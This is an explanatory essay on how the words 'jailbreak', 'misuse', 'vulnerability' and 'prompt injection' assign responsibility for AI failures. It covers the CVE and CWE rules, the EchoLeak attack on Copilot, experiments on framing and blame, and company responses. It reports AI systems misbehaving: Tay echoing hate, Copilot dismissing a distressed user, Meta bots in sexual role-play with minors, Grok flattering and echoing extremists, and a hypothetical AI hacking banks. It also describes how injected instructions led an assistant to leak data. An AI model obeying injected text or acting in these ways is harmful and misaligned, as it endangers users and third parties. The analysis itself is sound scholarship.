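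Calling an act misuse in this sense does not make the user solely responsible for preventing it. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" that runs from acquiring the means, through the harmful act and its effects, to the response afterwards. Different organisations can intervene at each stage. To prevent poisonings with an AI-designed poison, the developer can restrict access to the model, and governments can restrict access to the ingredients. The police can pursue the poisoner, but usually only after someone has misused the model.

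## How do these words differ from "vulnerability" and "exploit"?

Computer security has an older way of dividing up the job of preventing harm, based on the terms "vulnerability", a weakness in a product, and "exploit", the code or method that takes advantage of it. In the iPhone jailbreaks of 2007, the vulnerability was the flaw in the phone's web browser, and the exploit was the code the programmers wrote to get in through it. An owner could use such an exploit to install unapproved programs, and a thief could use one to take over a stranger's phone. Apple's task was the same either way, because fixing the flaw would stop them both.

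In a typical case, the maker ships a product with a weakness in it, usually without knowing. The engineers' association IEEE explains that a vulnerability does no harm until somebody is able to reach it and exploit it. Then one person writes an exploit, another sells it, and a third uses it to steal a hospital's records. The police go after those people, but the maker still has to write a patch, which protects customers against every exploit that relies on the weakness, including any that nobody has written yet.

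### The official definition

Much of the industry tracks vulnerabilities through CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue run by a voluntary international programme. Each entry has a number, so a software company, its customers and the person who found the vulnerability can be sure they are discussing the same one. The programme authorises organisations to assign the numbers, many of which are companies that number the vulnerabilities in their own products.

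The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". A system loses confidentiality when unauthorised people can read its data, integrity when they can alter that data, and availability when authorised users cannot use the system. More broadly, the definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". General-purpose malicious code does not count as a vulnerability, so the CVE catalogue lists faults in products and not the tools attackers make.

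The man who used a chatbot to get into his former partner's email breached her confidentiality, but he got no other customer's data from the chatbot, changed nothing in it, and did not stop it working for anyone else. Judged by the three harms, the chatbot had no vulnerability. The broader description might still cover the case, since a developer that trains a model to decline such requests has a policy, and the man got round it. But it is debatable whether a rule about what a model may write is a security policy. The programme leaves such questions to whoever assigns the number, and advises them to assign one if they cannot reach a clear decision.

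OpenAI is one of the companies that assign CVE numbers, but it does not assign them to jailbreaks. The policy OpenAI (2025) published in November lists jailbreaks among "AI model safety vulnerabilities", along with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It excludes the whole group from its CVE process and asks people to report these problems through other channels. OpenAI thus calls jailbreaks vulnerabilities but does not create the public record that vulnerabilities usually get.

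### A word without a partner

In this vocabulary, "jailbreak" corresponds to "exploit". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written for security practitioners, calls jailbreaks the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability. But there is no everyday word for the weakness that a jailbreak exploits. Anyone who hears that a thief used an exploit can ask what the weakness was and expect an answer that names a part of the product, whereas "He jailbroke the chatbot" sounds complete without mentioning a weakness.

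This may be partly an accident of timing. MITRE, the American nonprofit that serves as the CVE programme's secretariat, also keeps the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. According to a note in MITRE's *CWE-1426*, early research on a new technology usually concentrates on attacks and their effects rather than root causes. *CWE-1426* describes AI as "not well understood from a weakness perspective". If so, we would expect attacks to be named before weaknesses.

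Prompt injection followed that course. People had used the term for an attack for about two years when the list added an entry for the underlying weakness in November 2024. MITRE's *CWE-1427* names the weakness "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting" and records "prompt injection" only as an alternative, "attack-oriented" term. The official name places the fault in the product, which builds its prompts in a way that the model fails to tell the developer's instructions from other people's text.

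Jailbreaking has not reached that stage. The same entry warns that a jailbreak may have a different root cause, but does not name one. The closest candidate is CWE-1426, which covers products that do not adequately check a model's output against their security, content or privacy policy. It lists as one origin of this weakness that developers may overestimate how well input filters and model training work. This describes how many jailbreaks succeed fairly well, but MITRE discourages using the entry to classify real cases because its meaning may change as research advances.

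Companies and researchers also speak of a model's "vulnerability to jailbreaks". The phrase places the weakness in the product but identifies it only by the attack, so an engineer who reads it learns that something needs fixing but little about what.

Describing the user's act does not necessarily clear the maker of responsibility. VulDB's *Vulnerability*, a page on how the vulnerability database chooses its entries, sets the test as whether someone can use a product in a way they are not supposed to and violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. That could pass for a definition of misuse, yet the resulting entry names the product. The missing noun therefore matters less than whether anyone records a flaw against the product after a jailbreak reveals it.

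### When the user is the victim

Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a command to a database. An application built on a language model combines its developer's instructions with text from elsewhere, such as a web page, a document or an email. The model receives all of this as text and may obey instructions hidden in the part it was only supposed to read. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes Willison as saying that an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

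Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to summarise her email, and hidden instructions in one message lead the assistant to send her private files to a stranger. She is the user and has done nothing wrong, while the attacker never opened the application. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is trying to defeat the safeguards, and anyone who gets hurt is usually outside the conversation.

The division is less clear in practice. A customer can also type hostile instructions into a shop's chatbot to make it reveal the shop's data. This is still prompt injection, but the user is the attacker and the shop is the victim. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* reports that two widely used lists of AI threats, one from the security group OWASP and the other from MITRE, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. MITRE's list of weaknesses is more inclined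 to separate the two, as CWE-1427 shows. Willison complained in March 2024 that he kept seeing people say "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

EchoLeak, a prompt-injection vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how clear the responsibilities are when the user is the victim. Copilot is an AI assistant for office work that can draw on a company's internal documents. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft that an attacker could extract such data by emailing an employee, and Microsoft finished a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The employee did not have to click on anything. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen other products.

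The vulnerability entered the CVE catalogue on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the version kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a fault in Copilot that "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network", with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. In this description, the attacker is an unauthorised outsider and the weakness belongs to Microsoft's product. The employee whose data was at risk is not described as doing anything.

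Microsoft classed the vulnerability as critical, reported that nobody had exploited it, and told customers they needed to do nothing because it had already fixed the problem. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft published the entry purely for transparency. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* shows that Microsoft assigned the number itself and carries a label for services that run only on the provider's own machines. OpenAI's policy is generally not to number problems on its own servers, so a similar fault in ChatGPT might never have appeared in the catalogue.

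The terms also draw a company's attention to different victims. The victim of an attack like EchoLeak is a customer, who has a contract and can leave. When a jailbreak leads to harm, the customer is the attacker, and the injured person may have no relationship with the company. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that the company policies it studied accept reports of prompt injection much more often than reports of jailbreaking, and this difference in victims may help explain why. But the former partner whose mail the man read needs protection as much as any Copilot customer, and she has fewer ways to demand it.

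### What if there is nothing to patch?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a serious technical argument for leaving jailbreaks out of the CVE catalogue. CVE numbers exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", and models' susceptibility to hostile prompts is neither discrete nor fixable in the ordinary way.

Most software vulnerabilities are in specific lines of code that an engineer can find and change, and customers can check whether they have the new version. A language model's refusals come from the combined effect of billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to which ones are wrong. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that repairing a machine-learning model may involve retraining it, changing its architecture or even redefining its purpose. Users also find it hard to confirm a repair because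 they often cannot see which version of a hosted model they are using.

The boundary between correct and incorrect behaviour is vague as well. Cattell and colleagues write that models lack distinct "exploited and non-exploited states". Their example is a spam filter, which everyone expects to make mistakes. A report that it let through one unwanted message is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get messages past it deserves attention. Whether a chatbot's answer is correct can also depend on who is asking. Instructions for getting into someone else's account are wrong for the man in the story, but may be right for the woman who needs to settle her late father's bills.

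Finally, no one knows how to remove the problem completely. After a model is trained to refuse one jailbreak, another may still work, as happened early on with the numbered versions of DAN. NVIDIA concludes that a number would be useless when every model has the same susceptibility, since it would only restate a known fact about the technology. It makes one exception, for models that somebody has sabotaged by tampering with their training data, because users can identify and avoid the compromised file.

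NVIDIA compares a model to a database that answers whatever query it receives. If a website lets strangers send hostile queries, the website is at fault, because the database is working as designed. Similarly, NVIDIA argues, a jailbroken model "applies its parameters as trained", and the failure is that the surrounding application did not detect or limit the hostile prompt. In October 2025, the CVE Board's working group on AI, which was drafting guidance, gave the board a similar view, emphasising that most problems arise in applications and not in models (CVE Board, 2025).

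Part of this argument would also rule out ordinary software vulnerabilities, because a program with a bug still executes its code exactly as written. The relevant test is whether the result is what the maker intended or promised. Database makers don't promise that their products will refuse queries made for harmful purposes, but many AI developers train their models to decline harmful requests and tell the public so.

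Attributing a fault to the application rather than the model does not make the user responsible for it. OpenAI makes both the model and the application in ChatGPT, so the repair is its job whichever one the fault is recorded against. The distinction matters when one company releases a model for others to build on. NVIDIA's approach would then assign the repair to the deployer, which may be able to add a filter but had no say in how the developer trained the model.

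### Weaknesses that makers cannot remove

The CVE rules give NVIDIA some support. Under these rules, getting past "inherently imperfect" detection should not normally count as a vulnerability, and a trained refusal or a content filter looks like that kind of detection. The exceptions are for detection techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific faults in how a maker has implemented a technique. Past decisions have varied. Cattell and colleagues cite two weaknesses in security products that used machine learning. The one in Proofpoint's product received a CVE number, while the one in Cylance's malware detector received only a notice from the security coordination centre CERT.

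In other respects, the CVE Program's rules give much less support to the idea that an unfixable weakness is nobody's fault. Organisations should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, even for old products that will never receive another update. They may not refuse one solely because the technology is AI. If many products share a specification that there is no secure way to use, a single number covers the weakness in all of them. NVIDIA's objection that every model has the same problem therefore does not settle the matter, because the catalogue can already list problems common to a whole class of products.

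Two further rules resemble the jailbreak case more closely. Nobody can stop an attacker from flooding a website with traffic, so the flood does not count as a vulnerability, but a maker's failure to implement common defences against floods may. Physical attacks on a device usually fall outside the catalogue unless the product has a security feature that defends against them, or its maker has made a supported claim that the product does. For example, a phone that is supposed to erase its data after several wrong passwords has a vulnerability if somebody can defeat that feature. By analogy, a developer should answer for neglecting well-known defences and for safeguards that do not work as it claims, but not for every possible bad output.

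The meaning of "vulnerability" has also moved away from code before. An older CVE definition located the weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)". NVD's *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US government's vulnerability database, still reproduces that definition, and Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* adopts the same wording. Even that version allowed remedies other than new code, such as removing a feature entirely. The current definition does not mention code, and under the rules, a product can become vulnerable without any change to it, as when faster computers make an old form of encryption easy to break.

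Makers can accept responsibility for a weakness they cannot fully fix, as prompt injection shows. According to MITRE's entry, a model often has no way to distinguish malicious instructions from others. Microsoft closed the route that EchoLeak used, but that did not remove the weakness from language models in general, and Willison has long recommended designing applications to limit the "blast radius" of a successful attack. The same kind of duty makes sense for jailbreaks. A developer can make them harder to find, detect their use and limit what a successful one can do, even if it cannot promise that none will work.

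Making jailbreaks rarer is a less demanding duty than patching, but it is harder to check. A patch either closes a particular hole or doesn't, whereas a developer that says it has made jailbreaks rarer has to specify how often they worked before, how often they work now, and how much effort the attempts took. The technical differences are a good reason to record and measure jailbreaks in their own way, such as with severity scores, but not to treat the user's ingenuity as the whole explanation.

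### "Flaw", and who decides what the product was for

Cattell and colleagues propose a wider term, "flaw," which they define as any unexpected model behavior that falls outside the intent and scope set for the model's design. Intent is what the system is for, and scope is the range of inputs, outputs and uses that its makers consider valid, including known limitations. A flaw requires no attacker and no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model can therefore have a flaw if it is biased against a group its makers never tested, as can a chatbot that recommends a poisonous home remedy to a curious user.

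In 2021 the CVE Program's glossary defined a vulnerability as "a flaw" in a component, resulting from a weakness that someone could exploit. The proposal drops the exploitable weakness from that definition and instead measures the flaw against an extended model card, a published description of a model that would state its purpose, performance and limits as precisely as possible. One sample card includes a promise that the model's pictures will be safe for children and free of demographic bias.

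Someone who thinks a model has fallen short would submit their inputs and the outputs they believe it should not have produced. The company would check that the samples support the complaint, then decide whether the behaviour violates the card. Companies already have considerable power over such decisions in the CVE system, where the maker usually gets the first chance to assign a number, although others can dispute a refusal. If a vulnerability is already public and the maker declines to assign a number or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether to assign one.

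Under the flaw proposal, the company would have power over the standard as well, because "creators or deployers" define the intent and scope. The scope section is mainly for excluding known problems that the company does not intend to fix, or cannot fix, within the next year. In a sample statement, a language model has no protections, so prompt injections are out of scope. This is reasonable for a raw model that other developers will build on, and it warns them to add safeguards. But the maker of a popular chatbot could use its card to exclude jailbreaks in the same way. The chatbot would then count as having fewer flaws than a competitor's product whose card promised more, even if the chatbot were more dangerous.

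Cattell and colleagues anticipate some of this. They argue that the company "should not have sole authority" over whether a problem is recognised, and they propose an independent panel to hear appeals, with the power to examine confidential data. They also suggest a "common use" clause for general-purpose models. Once a certain share of users had adopted an unplanned use, the card would expand to include it, and people could report flaws in it. For example, if many people turned to a writing assistant for medical advice, its maker could not dismiss every bad answer as outside the design.

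The clause would protect people best against frequent, ordinary failures. The proposal does not say how common a use must be to count as common. In its procedure for unplanned uses, the panel assesses the severity of the harm only after deciding that the use is common. For a rare but serious request, such as asking for help to break into a former partner's email, whether the answer counts as a flaw would still depend mainly on what the developer had promised its model would refuse.

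## Does wording change whom people blame?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares "jailbreak" or "misuse" with neutral wording to see whether people assign blame differently. People might blame the man who read his former partner's email after hearing "He jailbroke the chatbot," where he is the subject, and blame the developer after hearing "The developer released a defective product," which doesn't mention him. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how people judge fires and road crashes, and from newer ones on how they divide blame when an AI system does harm.

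### One fire, two accounts

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, asked 236 Stanford students to read about Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a fire as she gets up from a restaurant table. About half read an agentive account, in which Mrs Smith is the subject of each important verb. She flops her napkin onto a candle, ignites the napkin, topples the candle and overturns the table. The others read a non-agentive account, in which the napkin flops and ignites, the candle topples and the table overturns. The students then rated her blame from 1 to 7 and decided how much of the restaurant's $1,500 loss she should pay.

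On average, readers of the agentive account rated Mrs Smith's blame at 4.83 and billed her $935, compared with 4.01 and $689 among the other readers. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If we picked one reader at random from each group, the reader of the agentive account would blame her more about 65% of the time.

In a second experiment, 179 students also learned how an independent panel had rated her blame. The agentive account still added $153 to the bill. But the panel's rating made more than three times as much difference, raising the average bill from $426 when the panel thought her barely to blame to $974 when it thought her almost completely to blame.

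The third experiment used an event that almost everyone knew. During the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast. He apologized for a "wardrobe malfunction", a phrase that does not mention a person. Fausey and Boroditsky had 589 people read either that he tore the bodice or that the bodice tore, and most also watched the video. Those who read that he tore it assigned him 39% of the blame, compared with 30% among the others, and the difference remained among people who watched the video.

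The agentive wording mainly moved blame from chance to Timberlake. The share readers attributed to chance fell from 43% to 34%, while Jackson's share did not reliably change. If "jailbreak" works the same way, it could increase the user's blame without reducing the developer's. Showing that the word *shifts* responsibility from developer to user would require evidence that the user's blame rises and the developer's falls.

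Court records show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of nearly 200,000 trials held from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Defendants were found guilty in 77% of the cases whose records included "burned it" and 57% of those with "it burned". But witnesses may have said "he burned it" more often when the defendant had in fact done so. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports this explanation. It found that people who watched someone cause damage were more likely to describe it with agentive verbs if they thought the act was intentional. The same uncertainty applies to Zhou, Smith and Lee's *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, which found grammatical differences between forum posts whose writers other users blamed and posts whose writers they excused.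 Journalists, too, may write "jailbreak" more often when a user actually worked to defeat a safeguard.

The napkin experiment has replicated well in English. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić's *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (2022) repeated it with American adults and found effects of about the original size. Sudo, Durant and colleagues' *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'* (2019) found effects on blame and the bill among undergraduates. With Croatian students, however, Tonković and colleagues found an effect on blame of only 0.18 standard deviations and none on the bill. For *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (2023), Posavec wrote thirteen new accident stories in Croatian and gave them to 462 young adults. Wording affected blame in four of the stories and punishment in none.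 The results may differ because of the language or because of the stories, since the English replications reused the napkin story.

Even where wording reliably changes whom people blame, the change can be a sensible response to new information. A reader who learns that Mrs Smith "ignited the napkin" may infer that the writer considers her careless, since the writer could have put it another way. People who read "jailbreak" likewise learn that the system had safeguards and that somebody got past them, and they may reasonably blame the user more as a result.

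Agentive wording can also help the person who uses it. Posavec describes an experiment by Wang and McGlone (2019) in which people read an apology for harmful conduct. When the apology was agentive, they judged the conduct less harmful and less intentional, and thought the person apologising was taking more responsibility. A company that avoids naming itself when it describes a failure may therefore gain less than it expects.

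### From road crashes to "jaywalking"

Reports of road crashes resemble reports of jailbreaks more closely, because both involve two parties and a writer can make either the subject. In an experiment by Tara Goddard, Kelcie Ralph and colleagues (2019), 999 people read one of three reports about a driver who killed a pedestrian. The first was headlined "Pedestrian struck and killed on east side" and called the event an accident, following habits the researchers had noticed in 200 news articles (Hannigan, 2021, *Research*). The second made the driver the subject and called the event a crash. According to *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2020), a summary of the research, this reduced blame for the victim by 30%.

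However, only the first report mentioned that the victim was wearing dark clothing, which gives readers a reason to think a careful driver might have missed him. Some of the 30% may be due to that detail rather than the wording.

A German version of the experiment better separates wording from facts. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, gave 1,537 people one of three reports. The second differed from the first in little except wording, while the third also explained that the man was crossing between a bus stop and a pharmacy, that the street had no pedestrian crossing, and that drivers there often broke the speed limit. The third report left out a statement that the driver had overlooked him.

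| Report | Driver's share of responsibility | Pedestrian's share | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 43.5% | 48.9% | 7.5% |
| Driver as the subject | 48.1% | 44.4% | 7.5% |
| Driver as the subject, with facts about the street | 54.8% | 33.2% | 12.0% |

Unlike in the Super Bowl experiment, rewording here did shift responsibility from one party to the other, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The added and omitted facts made a larger difference, and they also affected which remedies readers supported. Readers of the third report were more likely than readers of the first to support police checks on drivers, and less likely to support a campaign teaching pedestrians to cross safely. Rewording alone did not reliably change support for any remedy.

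This suggests that a news report would affect readers more by revealing that a developer had known about a bypass for weeks than by replacing "jailbreak" with "safeguard failure". Changing a single noun may have less effect than rewriting every sentence, as the German researchers did. They point out that research has found the English word "accident" has less effect on whether people think crashes are preventable than style guides assume.

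Words can also have long-term effects that these experiments would miss. The historian Peter Norton gives an example in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). In early twentieth-century American cities, people walked where they liked and children played in the street. When cars began to kill them in large numbers, the public mostly blamed drivers. In the 1920s, motor clubs promoted the word "jaywalker", together with school safety lessons and new traffic laws. "Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was someone too ignorant to walk properly in a city. An industry news service also supplied newspapers with accident reports that tended to blame pedestrians. Critics of motorists used the term "joy rider", but it did not restore pedestrians' free use of the street.

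The word "jaywalking" helped people accept a new rule, under which a person who walked into the road was in the wrong. "Misuse" could have a similar effect if people came to treat whatever a developer's usage policy forbids as improper. But Norton's history cannot show how much of the change was due to the word alone, because the lessons, laws and news reports arrived with it. Pedestrians also lost a customary right to a public street, whereas ChatGPT's users never had a comparable right to OpenAI's machines.

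American carmakers and safety campaigners had long blamed crashes on "the nut behind the wheel", meaning the driver. Ralph Nader attacked this way of talking in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). He argued that attention to drivers' mistakes had distracted people from dangerous design, including interiors that injured people in the "second collision", when their bodies struck the inside of the car. His argument did not depend on drivers being blameless. In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. Seat belts protect careless drivers as well as careful ones, and similarly, a developer may be able to prevent much of the harm from jailbreaks even if users deserve most of the blame. The argument for protective design is stronger for AI in one respect, because the person harmed by a jailbreak is usually someone other than the user.

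The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because of a control panel light that showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. They made serious mistakes while working from misleading information about the reactor.

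Elish's idea fits people who have little control over a system or little information about it, such as the curious user who received a poisonous home remedy. It is a much worse fit for the man who got past a chatbot's refusals, because he knew what he was asking for and kept trying until he got it. Blaming him isn't scapegoating, although it could still distract people from the developer's part.

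### How people divide blame for harm involving AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how much a user's request affects blame. British and American participants read that an AI system had hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a request from a user named Henry Brown. In one version, Brown orders it to make money by breaking into the accounts, while in another he only asks it to "generate money quickly" and the system decides to hack the bank. Participants rated Brown's and the AI's blame on scales from 0 to 100. When Brown ordered the hack, the average ratings were about 87 for him and 47 for the AI. When he did not, they were about 50 for him and 74 for the AI.

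Measured in standard deviations, the change in how much people blamed Brown was more than twice as large as the effect of wording on blame for Mrs Smith. The comparison is rough because the experiments were so different, but it suggests that blame depends much more on what a user asked for than on the verbs in a report.

The story calls Brown "a malicious user" when he orders the hack and just "a user" when he does not, so the label changed along with the act. The order to rob a bank probably explains most of the effect, since it leaves little doubt about his intentions, but the experiment cannot rule out some influence from the label. The AI does not refuse him in any version, so he never has to jailbreak it. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that people might judge him differently if they knew he was testing the system's safety.

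Another experiment in the series added the developer to the story. In the version with the malicious user, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but it released the system anyway to outpace competitors. Participants blamed Brown more than the developer, but they rated the two as having contributed similarly to the losses and thought the developer was better able to foresee them. These answers are consistent because blame is a separate judgment from cause and foresight.

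In the version with the innocent request, the developer had not tested the system properly, and Brown had left it running while he went grocery shopping. The developer said that users were supposed to supervise it continuously. Participants blamed Brown less than participants in the earlier experiment did, who had read nothing about the developer's conduct or the shopping trip, even though these details would seem to make him an ideal moral crumple zone. Ratings of the AI hardly differed between the experiments. A report that leaves out the developer may therefore make the user look worse, whether or not it includes the word "jailbreak".

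Users can still end up with blame that people first assigned to the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in cases of unintended harm, such as an AI system deleting a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

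Without the AI as an option, some of its share went to the victim or user instead of the company in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed it. Part of this increase is expected, because everyone else's share rises if jurors keep the remaining shares in proportion. After allowing for this, the researchers still found extra fault going to victims or users in 26 of 95 answers. One juror had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, so the company's share fell even though the AI's 15% had to be reassigned.

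No comparison group answered a second time with the AI still on the list, so some people may have changed their answers only because they reconsidered. Still, the results are a reason to be careful with sentences such as "the AI deleted the files". Such sentences seem to blame neither the user nor the company, but someone has to bear the loss, and it may not be the company.

The jurors' division of fault also reflected the facts as they saw them. Before dividing the fault, they had said whether each party caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it, and could have done so. When a juror's answers gave one party more reason to be at fault than another, the juror assigned that party at least as large a share in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random.

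In some cases the chatbot manipulates the user. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked participants who was responsible for manipulative chatbot designs. In a scenario about simulated authority, 22 held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. In another, about opaque reasoning, 13 chose the model, 11 the company and two the user. Some participants suspected that companies used disclaimers to deflect blame.

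Whom people blame may also depend on whom they have in mind. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants judged an AI system that helped decide which patients should get priority. Those who mentioned the developer or the user when explaining their answers blamed the developer slightly more, and those who mentioned neither blamed the AI more. It is unclear whether thinking about the developer led people to blame it or the other way round.

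### The missing experiment

A test of whether the word "jailbreak" changes whom people blame would have to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the effort it often describes. A user who spends hours defeating a safeguard may deserve more blame whatever we call it, because his persistence shows that he knew the system was supposed to refuse. Persistence does not prove a bad purpose, as the case of the woman settling her late father's bills shows. The effort required also affects how we should judge the developer. A safeguard that fails after one rewording reflects worse on its maker than one that takes an expert a week to defeat, but people call both failures jailbreaks.

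Researchers could give participants the full email story and change only one sentence. One group would read "He jailbroke the chatbot", another "He misused the chatbot", and a third "The chatbot's safeguards failed". A fourth would read only that the chatbot gave him the instructions. Within each group, the researchers would vary whether he tried for two minutes or three hours, and whether he wanted his former partner's mail or his late father's.

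Participants would rate the user and the developer separately on cause, blame, money owed and the duty to prevent a repeat. If they instead divided 100% between the two, any increase for the user would force a decrease for the developer. If "jailbroke" increased the user's blame but left the developer's ratings unchanged, the word would add blame without shifting it. A drop in the developer's rating on the duty to prevent a repeat would be stronger evidence of a shift, and more worrying, since the user cannot repair the model.

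The experiment would also need about 390 people per wording, or nearly 1,600 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, like the one in the German crash study. Carro and Lagnado had between 50 and 82 people in each group. Groups that size were enough to detect the large effects they found, but would usually be too small to detect this one. The experiment should also use several stories, since most of Posavec's accidents showed no effect of wording.

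## How have companies described failures of their own systems?

When a chatbot does something embarrassing or dangerous, reporters ask its maker for comment, and the reply is often the first explanation the public reads. Companies have blamed users, testers, old code, the technology in general, the model and themselves. Knowing how unusual the prompting was helps readers judge such a reply, because blaming the user is reasonable if only a determined expert could have caused the failure but misleading if an ordinary question would have caused it too.

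### Microsoft and its attackers

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and two messaging services and learned new language from them. In less than a day it was praising Hitler and wishing death on feminists. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" that had exploited a vulnerability. CNN (2016) explained that the attackers needed little skill. Some told Tay to repeat whatever they typed, and it did. Others tricked it into agreeing with them.

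Microsoft said its chatbot Tay had been attacked, which was a fair description, since users of the message board 4chan had encouraged one another to corrupt it. But a program that repeats strangers' words in public will eventually say something vile, even if nobody coordinates. Microsoft partly conceded this when it said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. It took responsibility for the oversight, accepting that prevention was its job, and shut Tay down.

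Microsoft conceded less about Copilot eight years later. In February 2024 the assistant told a user who had mentioned having post-traumatic stress disorder that it did not care if they lived or died. It also gave Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, mixed messages about suicide. According to the Daily Dot, Microsoft told the website Futurism that such responses were "an exploit, not a feature". The phrase alters the old programmers' joke "it's not a bug, it's a feature". By replacing "bug", which means a mistake by the software's maker, with "exploit", Microsoft shifted attention to a person who took advantage of something, without saying what they took advantage of.

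Microsoft said in a statement carried by Fortune (2024) that the behaviour was limited to a small number of prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems", and that people using the service as intended would not see it. Fraser disagreed, telling Bloomberg he had done nothing sneaky or tricky. BTW Media reported that other users insisted normal conversations were unsafe.

Both sides may have been right about different conversations. Some users were sharing a prompt designed to make Copilot act like a tyrant, and "crafted" describes that prompt well. It is a poor description of a question about suicide, because someone in real distress might ask it in much the same words. Microsoft strengthened its filters and its detection of such prompts, so it treated the problem as one it could reduce, whoever had caused it.

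### Manufactured tests and creative questions

Wall Street Journal staff held hundreds of conversations with Meta's chatbots over several months. In April 2025, the newspaper's article *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (Horwitz, 2025) reported that the bots had engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta said this use of its product was so manufactured that it was hypothetical. It said it had nevertheless made things harder for people who wanted to spend hours manipulating its products into extreme uses.

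Meta was right that the reporters had set out to find failures, but every test does that. A child could probably have got the same result without hours of effort. In an internal note quoted by the Journal, a Meta employee warned that the bots would break the rules within a few prompts, even for a user who said they were 13.

Meta also estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its bots' replies to users under 18 over a 30-day period. The estimate supports its claim that the Journal's conversations were not typical, though it still amounts to 200 replies in every million. After the Journal shared its findings, Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from using its main assistant for sexual role-play.

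Google gave two explanations when the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued it in October 2025. Starbuck said that Google's AI systems had invented accusations against him, including child rape. A Google spokesman, José Castañeda, replied that most of the claims concerned errors by an older chatbot, Bard, and that the company had addressed those errors in 2023. He described invented statements as a well-known problem with all language models, one that Google disclosed and worked to reduce. He added that anyone creative enough can get a chatbot to say something misleading.

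The first explanation places responsibility on the technology, and so on no particular company, while the second places it on the user. The second explanation is true of chatbots in general, but it doesn't show how much creativity Starbuck's questions required.

Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma, a model it publishes for developers, had invented a rape allegation against her when asked directly whether anyone had accused her of rape. Google responded that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool or for factual questions, and removed it from AI Studio, a website where people could try it. In the EU AI Act's terms, that intention would make the question misuse, but foreseeable misuse, because some people will always ask factual questions of a model that answers questions.

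### Four accounts of Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on his social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and too eager to please and be manipulated. He suggested that users had manipulated Grok, but he described the weakness as Grok's.

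Later that week xAI apologised and gave a different cause. It said that an update to the code around the model had been live for about 16 hours, and that old instructions in it had made Grok too ready to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The company said it had removed the code. The two accounts are compatible, since users supplied the extremist posts and xAI's instructions made Grok imitate them. But xAI's account was more useful for judging whether the problem would recur, because it identified code the company could remove. It also protected the model's reputation, because xAI said the model was not the cause.

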